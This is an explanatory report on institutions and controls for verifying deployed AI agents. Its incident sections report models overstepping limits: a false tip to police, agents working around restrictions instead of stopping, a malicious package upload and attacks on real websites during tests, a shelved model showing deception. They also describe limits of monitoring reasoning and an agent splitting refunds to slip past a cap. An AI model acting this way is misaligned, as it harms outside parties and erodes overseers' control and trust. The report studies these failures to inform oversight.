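# Institutions for verifying deployed AI agents

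## AI agents and what others need to verify about them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal with limited human direction. It plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. Companies use agents to write software, process insurance claims and answer customers, and individuals use them to shop, book travel and manage email. The people and organisations that deal with an agent often cannot check whom it acts for, what it is allowed to do, what it has done or how it will behave. Institutions for verifying deployed agents, those in use outside the laboratory, are the bodies, rules and shared technical systems that could make these checks possible. Few exist in mature form, and their advocates disagree about who should do the checking, who should pay for it and whether the law should require anyone to take part.

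### How a model becomes an agent

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to turn text input into text output. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Gradient Institute for Australia's AI Safety Institute, describes two layers of software that turn a model, which alone only produces output, into an agent. The harness runs a loop in which it converts the model's output into a command, sends the command to a tool and returns the result to the model as new input. The scaffold provides the resources the loop uses, such as a connection to an order database, a memory that lasts beyond one conversation, or control of a web browser.

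Suppose a shopper wants to return a pair of boots. The model first outputs a command to look up the order. The harness runs it, and the record shows that the boots were delivered nineteen days ago. A second command fetches the returns policy, which allows thirty days, and a third asks the payment system for a refund. If the payment system returns an error, the model may try something else on the next pass through the loop, such as offering store credit or transferring the shopper to a human employee. No one scripted this sequence in advance. A chatbot built on the same model would explain the returns policy and wait for the shopper's next message.

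Reid and colleagues distinguish agents from other systems by the loop, so a system without one is not an agent, however capable its model. Deployers can add approval points where the loop stops until a person agrees, and an agent with fewer of them has more autonomy. Gradient Institute's announcement of their work, *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents interacting*, describes the user as changing from an operator to a manager, who specifies a task and reviews the outcome.

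These layers matter to anyone checking an agent because tests of the model reveal little about a harness that lacks approval points, or a scaffold with access to the company's bank account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for examining one component in isolation and drawing a conclusion about the whole system or the organisation that runs it.

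### The parties to one refund

In the boots case, the retailer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work and sets its permissions. The retailer might let the agent issue refunds of up to $200 without human approval. The retailer is also the principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for. The developer, the company that trained the underlying model, may never hear of the dispute.

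The shopper might also send an agent to argue for the refund, which makes the shopper that agent's principal. Each principal's counterparty, the party on the other side of the dealing, is then the other's agent. Because each agent can affect what the other does, the two form a multi-agent system, although neither principal set out to build one.

In interviews with companies in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that businesses mostly keep agents for internal work whose output staff or automatic tests can check, or give them narrow customer-facing jobs under strict limits. Consumers, by contrast, can install OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that appeared in January 2026, without a risk department's approval, and some of these agents already appear among the users of company services.

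Real deployments often involve more parties. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, distinguishes the model developer, the agent developer, who builds the software around the model, and the cloud platform on which the agent runs. Each has a role in making an agent traceable. For example, the model developer should signal material changes to the model, and the deployer should keep the agent's credentials current. The facts that the shopper or the retailer might want to check are therefore spread across several companies, some of which deal with neither of them.

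### Verification gaps

A verification gap is a claim about an agent that others must rely on but have no trustworthy way to check. Whether a gap exists depends on who is relying on the claim. The retailer's log may be enough to convince its own staff that the agent offered a full refund, but it is much weaker evidence for the shopper, since the retailer could have edited it.

*Right to History* (2026) similarly distinguishes between knowing what an agent did, proving it to third parties, and verifying that the actions stayed within authorised bounds. It argues that engineers of existing agent software have built the layer that sets rules but neglected the layer that produces evidence. The paper promotes its own record system, so it may understate what the alternatives offer. The distinction still holds, because a rule that caps refunds at $200 doesn't prove to an outsider that the cap was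 in force on a given day.

Brundage and colleagues argue that a company's word is not enough because the company, despite its inside knowledge, has an interest in the result. They add that outsiders without that interest usually lack the access to judge. Public information seldom reveals the exact test conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

The proposals for new institutions depend on distinguishing several kinds of checking whose names overlap in everyday use. Brundage and colleagues use *verification* only for confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as the claim that the retailer's agent cannot refund more than $200 on its own. *Evaluation* means measuring or characterising something, whether or not anyone has made a claim about it. For example, an evaluator might run the agent through a thousand sample disputes and count the valid requests it rejects.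 *Assessment* means either activity or both.

An *audit* is broader and more formal. A qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An auditor of the retailer would therefore check who can raise the $200 limit and whether anyone reads the complaints. *Certification*, which may follow an audit, is a formal statement that a product or organisation met a named standard on a certain date. It is convenient for buyers because it reduces a lot of evidence to a yes or a no, but that also makes it less reliable as time passes. *Monitoring* means continuing to check, while the agent is in use, for changes that would undermine earlier findings. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as companies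 adjust models and the software around them.

Their own proposal covers the developers of the most capable models and leaves out companies that only deploy other developers' models, such as the boot retailer. They argue that an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model.

### Five questions about a deployed agent

Almost everything that an outsider needs to verify about an agent falls under one of five questions.

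1. Who is acting, and for whom? The retailer needs to know that the agent asking for money represents the person who bought the boots.
2. With what authority? The shopper's agent may be genuine and still lack permission to accept store credit in place of cash.
3. What did the agent do? If the refund never arrives, the shopper, the retailer and perhaps the card company need a record that none of them could have quietly rewritten.
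4. Will it behave as claimed? The retailer says that its agent treats valid claims fairly, and the shopper has seen it handle one.
5. What are many agents doing together? Thousands of shoppers' agents may press the same weakness in the retailer's system on the same afternoon, each of them within its instructions.

The Singapore Consensus combines the first three into a single requirement to establish "which agent did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation". They are still separate problems, because solving one can leave the next unsolved. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes identity binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, from delegation, which limits the authority that passes to each agent. Authority is much harder to establish when delegation runs through several agents. According to *AI Identity* (2026), when one agent hands a task to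 a second, which hands it to a third, no production system can establish who authorised the final action.

Knowing an agent's identity and authority is not enough to predict how it will behave. A bank may know whose agent it is dealing with but not how often that agent misreads invoices. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore separates the credential that shows who is acting, and with what authority, from a "Profile", a bounded claim about the agent's reliability.

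The question about many agents needs a separate answer because a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe. Tiberio Caetano, the Gradient Institute's chief scientist, made this point in a statement published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

### Four practices inside the deployer

Reid and colleagues approach the same ground from the deployer's side and concentrate on four governance practices that multi-agent systems put under strain.

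Attribution assigns responsibility for an outcome to the agents and principals whose actions produced it, so it requires knowing who acted, for whom, and what they did. This is a matter of keeping records when only one agent is involved, but when there are several, an investigator may have to reconstruct a chain of messages. Investigators sometimes find that no one was at fault, because the harm came from many steps that were each reasonable. Authorisation ensures that every agent acts with a mandate from a principal. When an agent creates helpers, they should generally receive only some of its permissions.

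Oversight keeps agents' activity, both individual and collective, visible to people who can interpret it and intervene in time to stop them. Evaluation establishes whether the agents, and the system they form, are fit for purpose, both at deployment and throughout their use. It addresses whether an agent will behave as claimed, but it also covers the question about many agents, because Reid and colleagues insist on testing the assembled system as well as its parts. All four practices depend on identity management, so Reid and colleagues do not list it as a fifth.

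A retailer carries out the practices on its own agents, while whoever has to rely on the result asks the questions. The retailer could perform all four practices very well without the shopper learning any of the answers.

### Three settings, and the deployer's shrinking reach

Even the deployer's ability to check and correct an agent depends on who governs the other agents it interacts with. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance shared by any two agents in an interaction. They distinguish singular governance, federated governance and open environments, which this report calls single-organisation, federated and open settings.

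In a single-organisation setting, one organisation governs every agent. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company's assistant for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The assistant passes on a plain-text request without the departure city or class of travel. A booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and buys a business-class fare from the wrong airport. The mistake is expensive, but the company controls both agents. Its staff can read both agents' records, replace the free text with a form that has required fields, test the agents together and switch off either one.

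In a federated setting, several organisations share agreed rules. Reid and colleagues describe a procurement agent that negotiates with suppliers' agents in an online marketplace. Its principal authorises $20,000, realises some days later that the figure should have been $10,000, and lowers the limit in the company's access system. But the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, and it closes a deal above the new limit. The company can find and repair that fault, but it cannot cancel the purchase on its own, because another organisation now holds a commitment and may already have shipped the goods. The practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process. The company also cannot inspect the seller's agent. Shared rules can restore some of the lost control if the other members accept them, for example through a cooling-off period before deals become final, a common log, or joint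 testing.

An open setting has no common authority. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) describes an agent that browses websites for the best price on materials and encounters a sales agent, a pricing bot or something malicious, with no way to verify who is behind it. There may be no dispute process and no identifiable person to pursue. The deployer still controls its own agent, so it can restrict the agent's tools, cap its spending and treat everything a counterparty sends as potentially hostile. It can also adopt voluntary standards for identity and conduct, but these help only with counterparties that have adopted them too.

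Reid and colleagues describe how the basis for trust changes with the setting. Inside one organisation, people trust agents they know directly. Under shared rules, participants trust each other based on the assurance the framework provides. In open settings, others must verify an agent's trustworthiness afresh or assume it is untrustworthy, and past good behaviour is weak evidence because an adversary can stage it.

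A deployer can easily misjudge its setting, as the refund dispute shows. A retailer that designed its service agent for human customers may believe that it runs a single-organisation system, but this stops being true once a shopper's agent joins the conversation. The setting is then federated if the shopper has logged in and can be held to the retailer's terms, or open if the agent is anonymous and arrives through the public chat window. Reid and colleagues warn of this misclassification. They also state that an organisation enters the wider settings by choosing to operate there, which does not quite fit this case, because the customer makes the choice. The retailer may not find out, since it cannot force agents to declare themselves and capable agents increasingly get past the puzzles that websites use to tell people from machines.

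### Why rules for human staff carry over only in part

Employers have always had to rely on people whose minds they cannot inspect, and Reid and colleagues think organisations should apply much of this experience to AI agents. Their examples are narrow permissions for each role, separation of duties so that nobody can both initiate and approve a consequential action, audit trails, and due diligence on suppliers and counterparties. They also want an identifiable person or organisation to answer for each agent, as a manager answers for a team.

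Human supervision of agents is limited partly by their speed. A supervisor can review a clerk's refunds at the end of the day, but an agent may have issued thousands by then. If the supervisor must approve each refund in advance, they soon start approving them without reading. Reid and colleagues suggest sending only risky or irreversible actions to people and leaving the rest to automatic rules. They would also add known errors to the reviewers' queue and count how many the reviewers catch, which is a useful test of whether human approval is reliable.

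If one copy of an agent misreads a returns policy, a thousand other copies are likely to misread it the same way, whereas if one human clerk misreads it, the next clerk will probably read it correctly. Having a different model check the agent's work helps less than one might hope. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of that agreement will be chance, but a company that counts two agreeing models as two independent opinions is overestimating its safeguards.

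Employment also assumes a lasting person with a name and something to lose. Dismissal does not deter an agent, and the agent may be gone before anyone considers dismissing it. The Singapore Consensus describes systems that create, clone and destroy task-specific agents so quickly that permanent credentials are impractical. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes tracing each action back to a human principal who can bear responsibility, instead of asking whether the same agent persists. The tracing would use cryptographic signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce.

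Finally, a manager can usually read what employees write to one another. Most agents today also exchange messages in ordinary language, but this is partly an accident of how developers train language models, and further training for performance can make their language harder to read. Reid and colleagues cite the system card (published safety documentation) for Anthropic's Fable 5, which discusses the model's tendency to produce illegible reasoning after such training. Legible text can also mislead, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the strategy it acts on. Reid and colleagues still rate written reasoning among the best tools available for monitoring an agent, which suggests that the alternatives are weak.

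Proposals for closing verification gaps differ on who should do the work. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors with deep access to confidential information to examine AI companies' controls. A second proposal is for government to license independent verification organisations, private bodies that check AI systems against safety outcomes set by government. Insurers could demand evidence before they cover an agent's mistakes, and public inspectors could examine companies directly. Other proposals rely less on an examiner and more on shared systems for identity, delegation and records, which the parties to a transaction could use to check one another. Still others call for bodies that watch many agents at once and can slow or halt them with circuit breakers, preset rules that take effect when measured activity crosses a limit.

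## Evidence on how large the gaps are

Incident reports give the most detailed evidence on verification gaps because they show who could not check what, and for how long. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's AI models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the submission, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

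Anthropic described a wider group of cases on 9 October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and the company's own work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government agency sites. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

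Until Anthropic came forward, the police had no confirmed answer to the first three of the five questions: who was acting and for whom, with what authority, and what the agent had done. The spam label kept the tip from detectives and did not identify its source. Anthropic's gap was narrower. As both developer and deployer, it could establish whose agent this was, but for some of those two months it did not know what the agent had done. The published figure combines the time to detection with the time from detection to disclosure. Better monitoring would shorten the first, while a legal duty to report would shorten only the second.

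These were favourable conditions for checking an agent, because one organisation governed it, held its records and employed specialists in model misbehaviour. A small business that rents an agent has few of these advantages, and its delays are probably longer. But tests often give agents stranger tasks than customers do, so the cases are weak evidence of how often an ordinary deployment goes wrong.

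### Earlier incidents, and the ones nobody found

More serious incidents had come to light in the summer. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that models including Mythos 5 and an internal research model gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-release cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

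The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that all four incidents arose in tests built by the same partner. Using an outside tester had therefore added another organisation whose controls needed checking.

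In its later assessment, Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned (contrary to what their developer intended) but narrow in scope. It reported that the models kept to the exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to conceal evidence. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In one follow-up experiment, however, staff edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic published that transcript, so outsiders can examine this part of its account.

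The search found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, but the failure rate is unknown because no one knows how many incidents the search missed. If a search catches a fraction *d* of the failures and finds *n*, the true number is roughly *n*/*d*. Finding four would imply about five failures if the search catches 80% of them, and about forty if it catches 10%. A company could estimate *d* by planting known failures among the records and counting how many the search finds, much as Reid and colleagues suggest for human reviewers. This would not measure how well the search catches kinds of failure that no one thought to plant.

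The same problem makes comparisons between companies unreliable. A developer that searches thoroughly and publishes the results will appear less safe than one that does neither, so Anthropic's disclosures don't show whether Claude misbehaves more than its rivals. Complaints from victims are a poor substitute. The Philadelphia police, for example, had the false tip all along, but it was in spam, so they had little reason to trace it.

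### The UK regulator's enquiries

On 8 October 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, announced that it had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, about recent tests and deployments of agents. These enquiries are not findings that anyone broke the law. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) describes the reported cases behind them, in which agents bypassed protections, used unauthorised channels and sometimes reached external systems such as Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

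The ICO also named ten developers that had changed, or promised to change, how they handle personal data. Those commitments came from a separate programme on foundation models, the general-purpose models on which agents run, and do not establish how the agents behave. The ICO has gone further with xAI's Grok chatbot by opening a formal investigation.

Alongside the enquiries, the ICO asked developers, deployers and independent experts how organisations manage the data protection risks of agents. It set a deadline of 20 November and plans to use the answers in guidance and a statutory code of practice (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). This suggests that a national regulator with an interest in agents still depends heavily on companies to tell it what those agents do.

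### What developers publish about their agents

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed the market rather than individual incidents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They recorded 45 items of information about each of 30 prominent general-purpose agents, as these stood on 31 December 2025. They used public documents, websites and demonstrations, and ran no tests of their own. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

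| Public information about the agent | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |
| Stable technical details by which websites can recognise it | 7 |
| Detailed traces of its actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| A safety document specific to the agent | 4 |
| No internal safety results | 25 |
| No information about third-party testing | 23 |
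| Documented third-party testing | 3 |

The three agents with documented outside testing, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex, come from just two companies. Even when a developer mentions an outside test, the public may learn little from it. For example, PacketLabs ran penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system, on HubSpot's Breeze agents, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results.

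A developer may have tested an agent's safety without publishing the results. A business that buys the agent may see them under a confidentiality agreement, and Staufer and colleagues would not know. But someone who merely deals with the agent, like the shopper in the refund dispute, usually has only the public record, so the Index comes close to measuring the gap for that person.

Some of the gaps in identity are a matter of choice. Six agents present themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would, which makes their traffic look human. ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents to attach a cryptographic signature to each web request, which the receiving site can check against a key that OpenAI publishes. The other developers could have used the same technology, but they had not adopted it or had not disclosed doing so.

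The Index also reports that almost all the agents rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a fault in one family could affect products from many companies. A business that builds its own agent on a vendor's platform cannot inspect the underlying model, and the vendor cannot foresee every way the business will use the agent.

The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found limited safety information. The second edition used much stricter inclusion criteria, so comparing the two does not show a trend. Its figures are almost a year old and leave out both specialised products for fields such as law and agents that companies build for internal use.

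### 1.5 million agents and 17,000 owners

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in late January 2026, advertised 1.5 million registered agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, puts the number of owner records at about 17,000, or an average of 88 agents per owner. This count became known by accident, after Wiz researchers browsing the site as ordinary visitors found a database key in its web code within minutes. Such keys can safely be public if the database limits what each visitor may read, but Moltbook had not set those limits.

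Owners weren't verified, so one person could have held several owner records, and the average doesn't show whether a few owners controlled most of the agents. Some registered agents may not have been AI agents, because Moltbook couldn't tell agents from humans or simple programs. It didn't limit the rate of registration, so a short program could create millions of accounts, and a human could post as an agent by sending a simple web request.

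Reid and colleagues cite the count as evidence that people fabricate identities, which would let one party pose as many and, for example, inflate its own reputation. Wiz attributes the missing safeguards to how new such platforms are. The count shows that fabrication was easy, but not how many owners intended to deceive anyone, since running several agents openly is ordinary.

The same flaw meant that, while the database was open, the site's posts were not reliable evidence of what agents had done. Wiz found login credentials for every registered agent, which an intruder could have used to post as any of them, and its researchers were able to alter existing posts. Moltbook fixed the vulnerabilities a little over three hours after Wiz first contacted it.

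### How much of the agents' toolkit AI helped to write

Agents also depend on tools whose origins their deployers may not know. Reid and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute figures in which signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. The original study, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), measured something narrower than the share of tools that AI wrote.

Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools, such as a tool for searching for tickets or sending a payment. The share of new servers that showed any sign of AI assistance within 30 days of their creation rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Across the whole period, 28% of servers and 36% of tools met that test.

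A server counted as AI-assisted if it had a label crediting an AI co-author, a settings file for an AI coding assistant, a contribution from a known AI account, or a mention of an AI tool in the notes on a change. This method misses help that developers did not label, so Stein regards the figures as an underestimate of AI assistance. They could still overstate AI authorship, because a settings file qualifies a server even if the assistant wrote very little of it. Some of the rise might also come from developers labelling AI help more often. AI assistance clearly became common, but the 62% figure is not the proportion of tools without a human author.

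AI help in writing a tool does not make it unsafe, but the growing number of tools makes them difficult to check. The public collection grew about 36-fold between January 2025 and February 2026. Over the same period, servers able to make payments rose from 47 to 1,578. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. These percentages are a rough guide to what agents do, because downloads count installations, not actions, and Stein could match only about a fifth of the servers to download records.

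### Will checking fall further behind?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini et al., 2026) argues that the cost of automation falls faster than the cost of checking. It assumes that the cost of automating a task falls rapidly once its results can be measured, while checking still depends on human time and expertise, which are scarce and grow slowly. Agents can then do more and more work that people cannot afford to verify. The paper also assumes that companies keep the savings from using agents while other people bear part of the harm, so companies would deploy them anyway.

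Suppose it costs the boot retailer 50 cents to have its agent handle a refund request, and a human review costs $1. The review triples the cost of each request. If the agent's cost falls to 5 cents, the same review multiplies the cost by 21, and a retailer that insists on it will struggle to compete with one that doesn't. Now suppose the agent makes a mistake in one case out of fifty, and each mistake costs $60 in total, of which the retailer bears $15. A review that catches every mistake prevents an average loss of $1.20 per request, which is more than the review costs. But it saves the retailer only 30 cents, so the retailer skips it. This result depends heavily on the third premise, because a retailer that bore the full loss would pay for the review however cheap its agent became.

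The second premise is the most open to challenge, since AI can make checking easier too. The strongest counterexample is mathematics, where the effort of checking work has fallen sharply along with the effort of producing it. An AI system can write a proof in a language such as Lean, and a comparatively small program then checks every step against the rules of logic, so nobody has to trust the author. A longer proof takes more computer time but hardly any more human time. People still have to confirm that the theorem, as stated in the formal language, is the one they meant, but they don't have to read the proof.

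How far this extends depends on whether someone can state in advance what a correct result is. Reid and colleagues note that programs can check much of the output of software engineering, where errors also surface quickly, but that legal work needs a qualified practitioner's judgement and a long-term plan may have no right answer to compare it with. A single refund involves both kinds of checking. A program can confirm that the agent stayed under its $200 limit, but deciding whether it treated the customer fairly takes some judgement. Of the five questions, those about identity, authority and past actions look most like the proof, because once reliable signatures and records exist, checking them takes very little work. The other two, about future behaviour and the combined effect of many agents, are harder to reduce to a rule.

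AI can also help with judgement, though less decisively. Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort all 177,436 tools, which few research teams could do by hand, and asked 14 experts to label 100 tools each as a check. The experts agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool reads, reasons or acts, and 78% of the time on the kind of work it supports. But the experts' agreement with each other on the kind of work was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so their labels don't provide a firm standard for judging an automated check.

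The economic argument is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it is fairly persuasive for tasks that require judgement. Even for those tasks, cheaper checking can change what companies do. If an AI reviewer cut the cost of checking a refund from $1 to 10 cents, the retailer would gain from using it as long as it caught more than a third of the mistakes. Finding out whether it does still requires someone to establish the right answer in a sample of cases, which remains expensive.

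## The case for company-run controls with outside auditors

The company that runs an agent can usually check it at the lowest cost, so many AI companies and the current US administration would base verification inside that company. Under this approach, developers and deployers verify their own agents, a separate internal team and an outside auditor examine whether the controls work, and the board makes sure that the company fixes any problems they find.

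### Why start inside the company

A company that runs an agent already holds the evidence. The boot retailer's servers contain every message its agent received, every command it issued and the permissions it had at the time. The developer has the model, its earlier versions and the records of its training. An outsider would have to know that each of these exists and ask for it.

The company can also act within minutes. Suppose a faulty agent issues ten wrongful refunds a minute, at $60 each. The company loses $3,000 if staff stop the agent after five minutes, but $288,000 if the fault runs through an eight-hour working day. An auditor who visits every quarter can establish what went wrong only after the money is lost.

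Finally, the company controls the software around the model, so it can block some failures instead of detecting them later. If that software rejects any refund above $200, the model can't issue a larger one, no matter how persuasive the customer is or how the model reasons. Only the developer can retrain a model or decide not to release it.

Supporters add that companies have a commercial reason to use these powers well. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying "Safety is how trust is earned". This incentive works only if customers can tell a careful company from a careless one, and helping them do so is a large part of the outside auditor's job. Holding the evidence also doesn't guarantee that anyone looks at it. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report its model's false tip to the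 Philadelphia police.

### The White House accord

The most prominent version of this approach is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named for the administration's new official term for AI. President Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of six companies: Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

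The text is short, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of it. It concerns companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable ones, and commits each signatory to four layers of "controls and audits":

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
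- **An internal team.** Its members have the power to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company remedies any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** This outside party independently assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
- **An independent board committee.** Its directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensure that the company remedies what they identify.

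The accord is written about models, but its clause about entering systems makes it relevant to agents. Mascellino connects it to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond test environments.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met and agreed on them. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

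| Part of the accord | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| Internal team | Form the team | – |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor | – |
| Board committee | – | Aim to meet and review compliance |

The December list names SpaceX instead of xAI, which SpaceX acquired earlier in the year. As of 6 December the commitments were still voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

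The schedule limits what the first round can achieve. The companies are to hire auditors a month before minimum standards for the controls are due, so some auditors may start with little to audit against. The board committees aim to meet by the deadline for those standards. Their first review can establish whether the controls exist, but probably not whether they work.

The auditor's job has also become less clear. In the accord, the auditor assesses the company's controls, but the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to hiring one "to monitor model safety". An evaluator of the model might test whether it can break into a computer, while an auditor of the controls would check whether the company's alarm would have gone off and whether anyone would have responded. A company could hire a competent firm to evaluate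 the model without having its controls audited.

### What deployers should do

The boot retailer did not sign the accord, and most deployers don't train frontier models. Guidance on running agents is more useful to them.

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, and the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority updated it on 20 May. Under the first two of its four parts, organisations should assess the risks and limit the agent's autonomy, tools and data, then set checkpoints at which a human must approve an action (FutureCIO, *Singapore unveils new Model AI governance framework for agentic AI*, 2026). The other two parts cover technical controls throughout the agent's life and the responsibilities of the people who use it.

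Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that the May update added case studies and advice on multi-agent systems, agents supplied by third parties, and automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily). IMDA insists that humans remain accountable but accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale. Deployers therefore have to decide which actions need human oversight.

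In October IMDA added a starter kit for testing agents. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, reports that the kit checks the tools an agent used, the data it accessed and the decisions it made. Checking only the final answer would miss some failures, such as the retailer's agent paying the correct refund after reading another customer's file.

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, Australia's cyber security agency and its partners in other countries similarly advise deployers to name an owner for each agent, limit its permissions, require human approval at certain points and log its activity. Their guidance overlaps with Singapore's enough that a deployer could follow both with one set of controls.

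### One refund through the controls

Suppose a customer tells the retailer's agent that a $1,900 order never arrived and asks for a refund to a different card from the one used for the purchase. The story is false but convincing, and the model decides to issue the refund.

Before that conversation, the head of customer service, who is the agent's named owner, set its refund limit at $200. She also withheld the tool that changes a customer's payment details, since the agent rarely needs it. When the model outputs a command to refund $1,900, the harness compares the amount with the limit, blocks the command and sends the case to an employee.

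The employee's review is useful only if he looks at the right evidence. The agent's summary may repeat the customer's story, so the approval screen should also show the delivery record and the mismatch between the cards. If he sees only the summary and an approval button, he will probably approve the payment. The log records the attempted command, the rule that stopped it, what the employee saw and what he decided. It should be stored where the agent cannot edit it.

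Suppose the agent tries ten refunds of $190 instead. Agents often try another route when one fails. Each refund is under the limit, so if the owner hasn't capped total refunds for an order, the harness lets all ten through and the retailer loses $1,900, even though every control worked as designed.

The other layers exist for failures like this one. An internal team that samples the log could notice ten payments against one order and add the missing cap. An outside auditor could try the same trick on a test copy of the agent, then ask for proof that the new cap was in force on dates the auditor chooses. A board committee would learn how long the cap had been missing and ask whether other agents have the same fault. The accord commits only its six signatories to these layers, and a small retailer would probably have none of them.

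### Evidence that companies act on what they find

The best recent evidence for internal controls is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October 2026. The model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to safety chief Saachi Jain. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The second fault is particularly serious in an agent, because deployers rely on the agent to respect any permissions that the software does not enforce.

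Based on its own tests, OpenAI gave up a planned release in a very competitive market. An outside assessor would have needed early access to the model to reach the same conclusion, and would have had no power to stop the release. In November OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

One shelved model doesn't establish how reliable the tests are. Outsiders know that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, but not whether other models passed when they should have failed. The decision also came during a run of widely reported incidents and a day before the accord, so OpenAI may have been more cautious than usual.

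Other evidence from the same company points the other way. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that account is right, staff found the danger, but the controls failed when someone with authority had to act.

This is a good argument for the accord's board committee, which would receive reports directly from the internal team and the auditors. Executives would find it harder to ignore a warning that independent directors had also read. But the committee can act only on the information it receives, and its members need enough technical knowledge to recognise a serious warning among routine ones.

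### No penalty, no definition, no finishing date

The accord sets no penalty for signatories that ignore it. The administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, a position the vice president defended on the day of the signing (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Supporters can reply that the deadlines are public and that the government is paying attention. In October the task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The signatories also accepted in the accord that turning the commitments into law may eventually make sense.

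Public pressure should work better for commitments that outsiders can easily check. In January, journalists can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company without one will have visibly missed a deadline. It will be harder for them to find out whether a company's controls work. AI companies also have a mixed record on voluntary pledges, and the signatories do not agree on how much the accord settles. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

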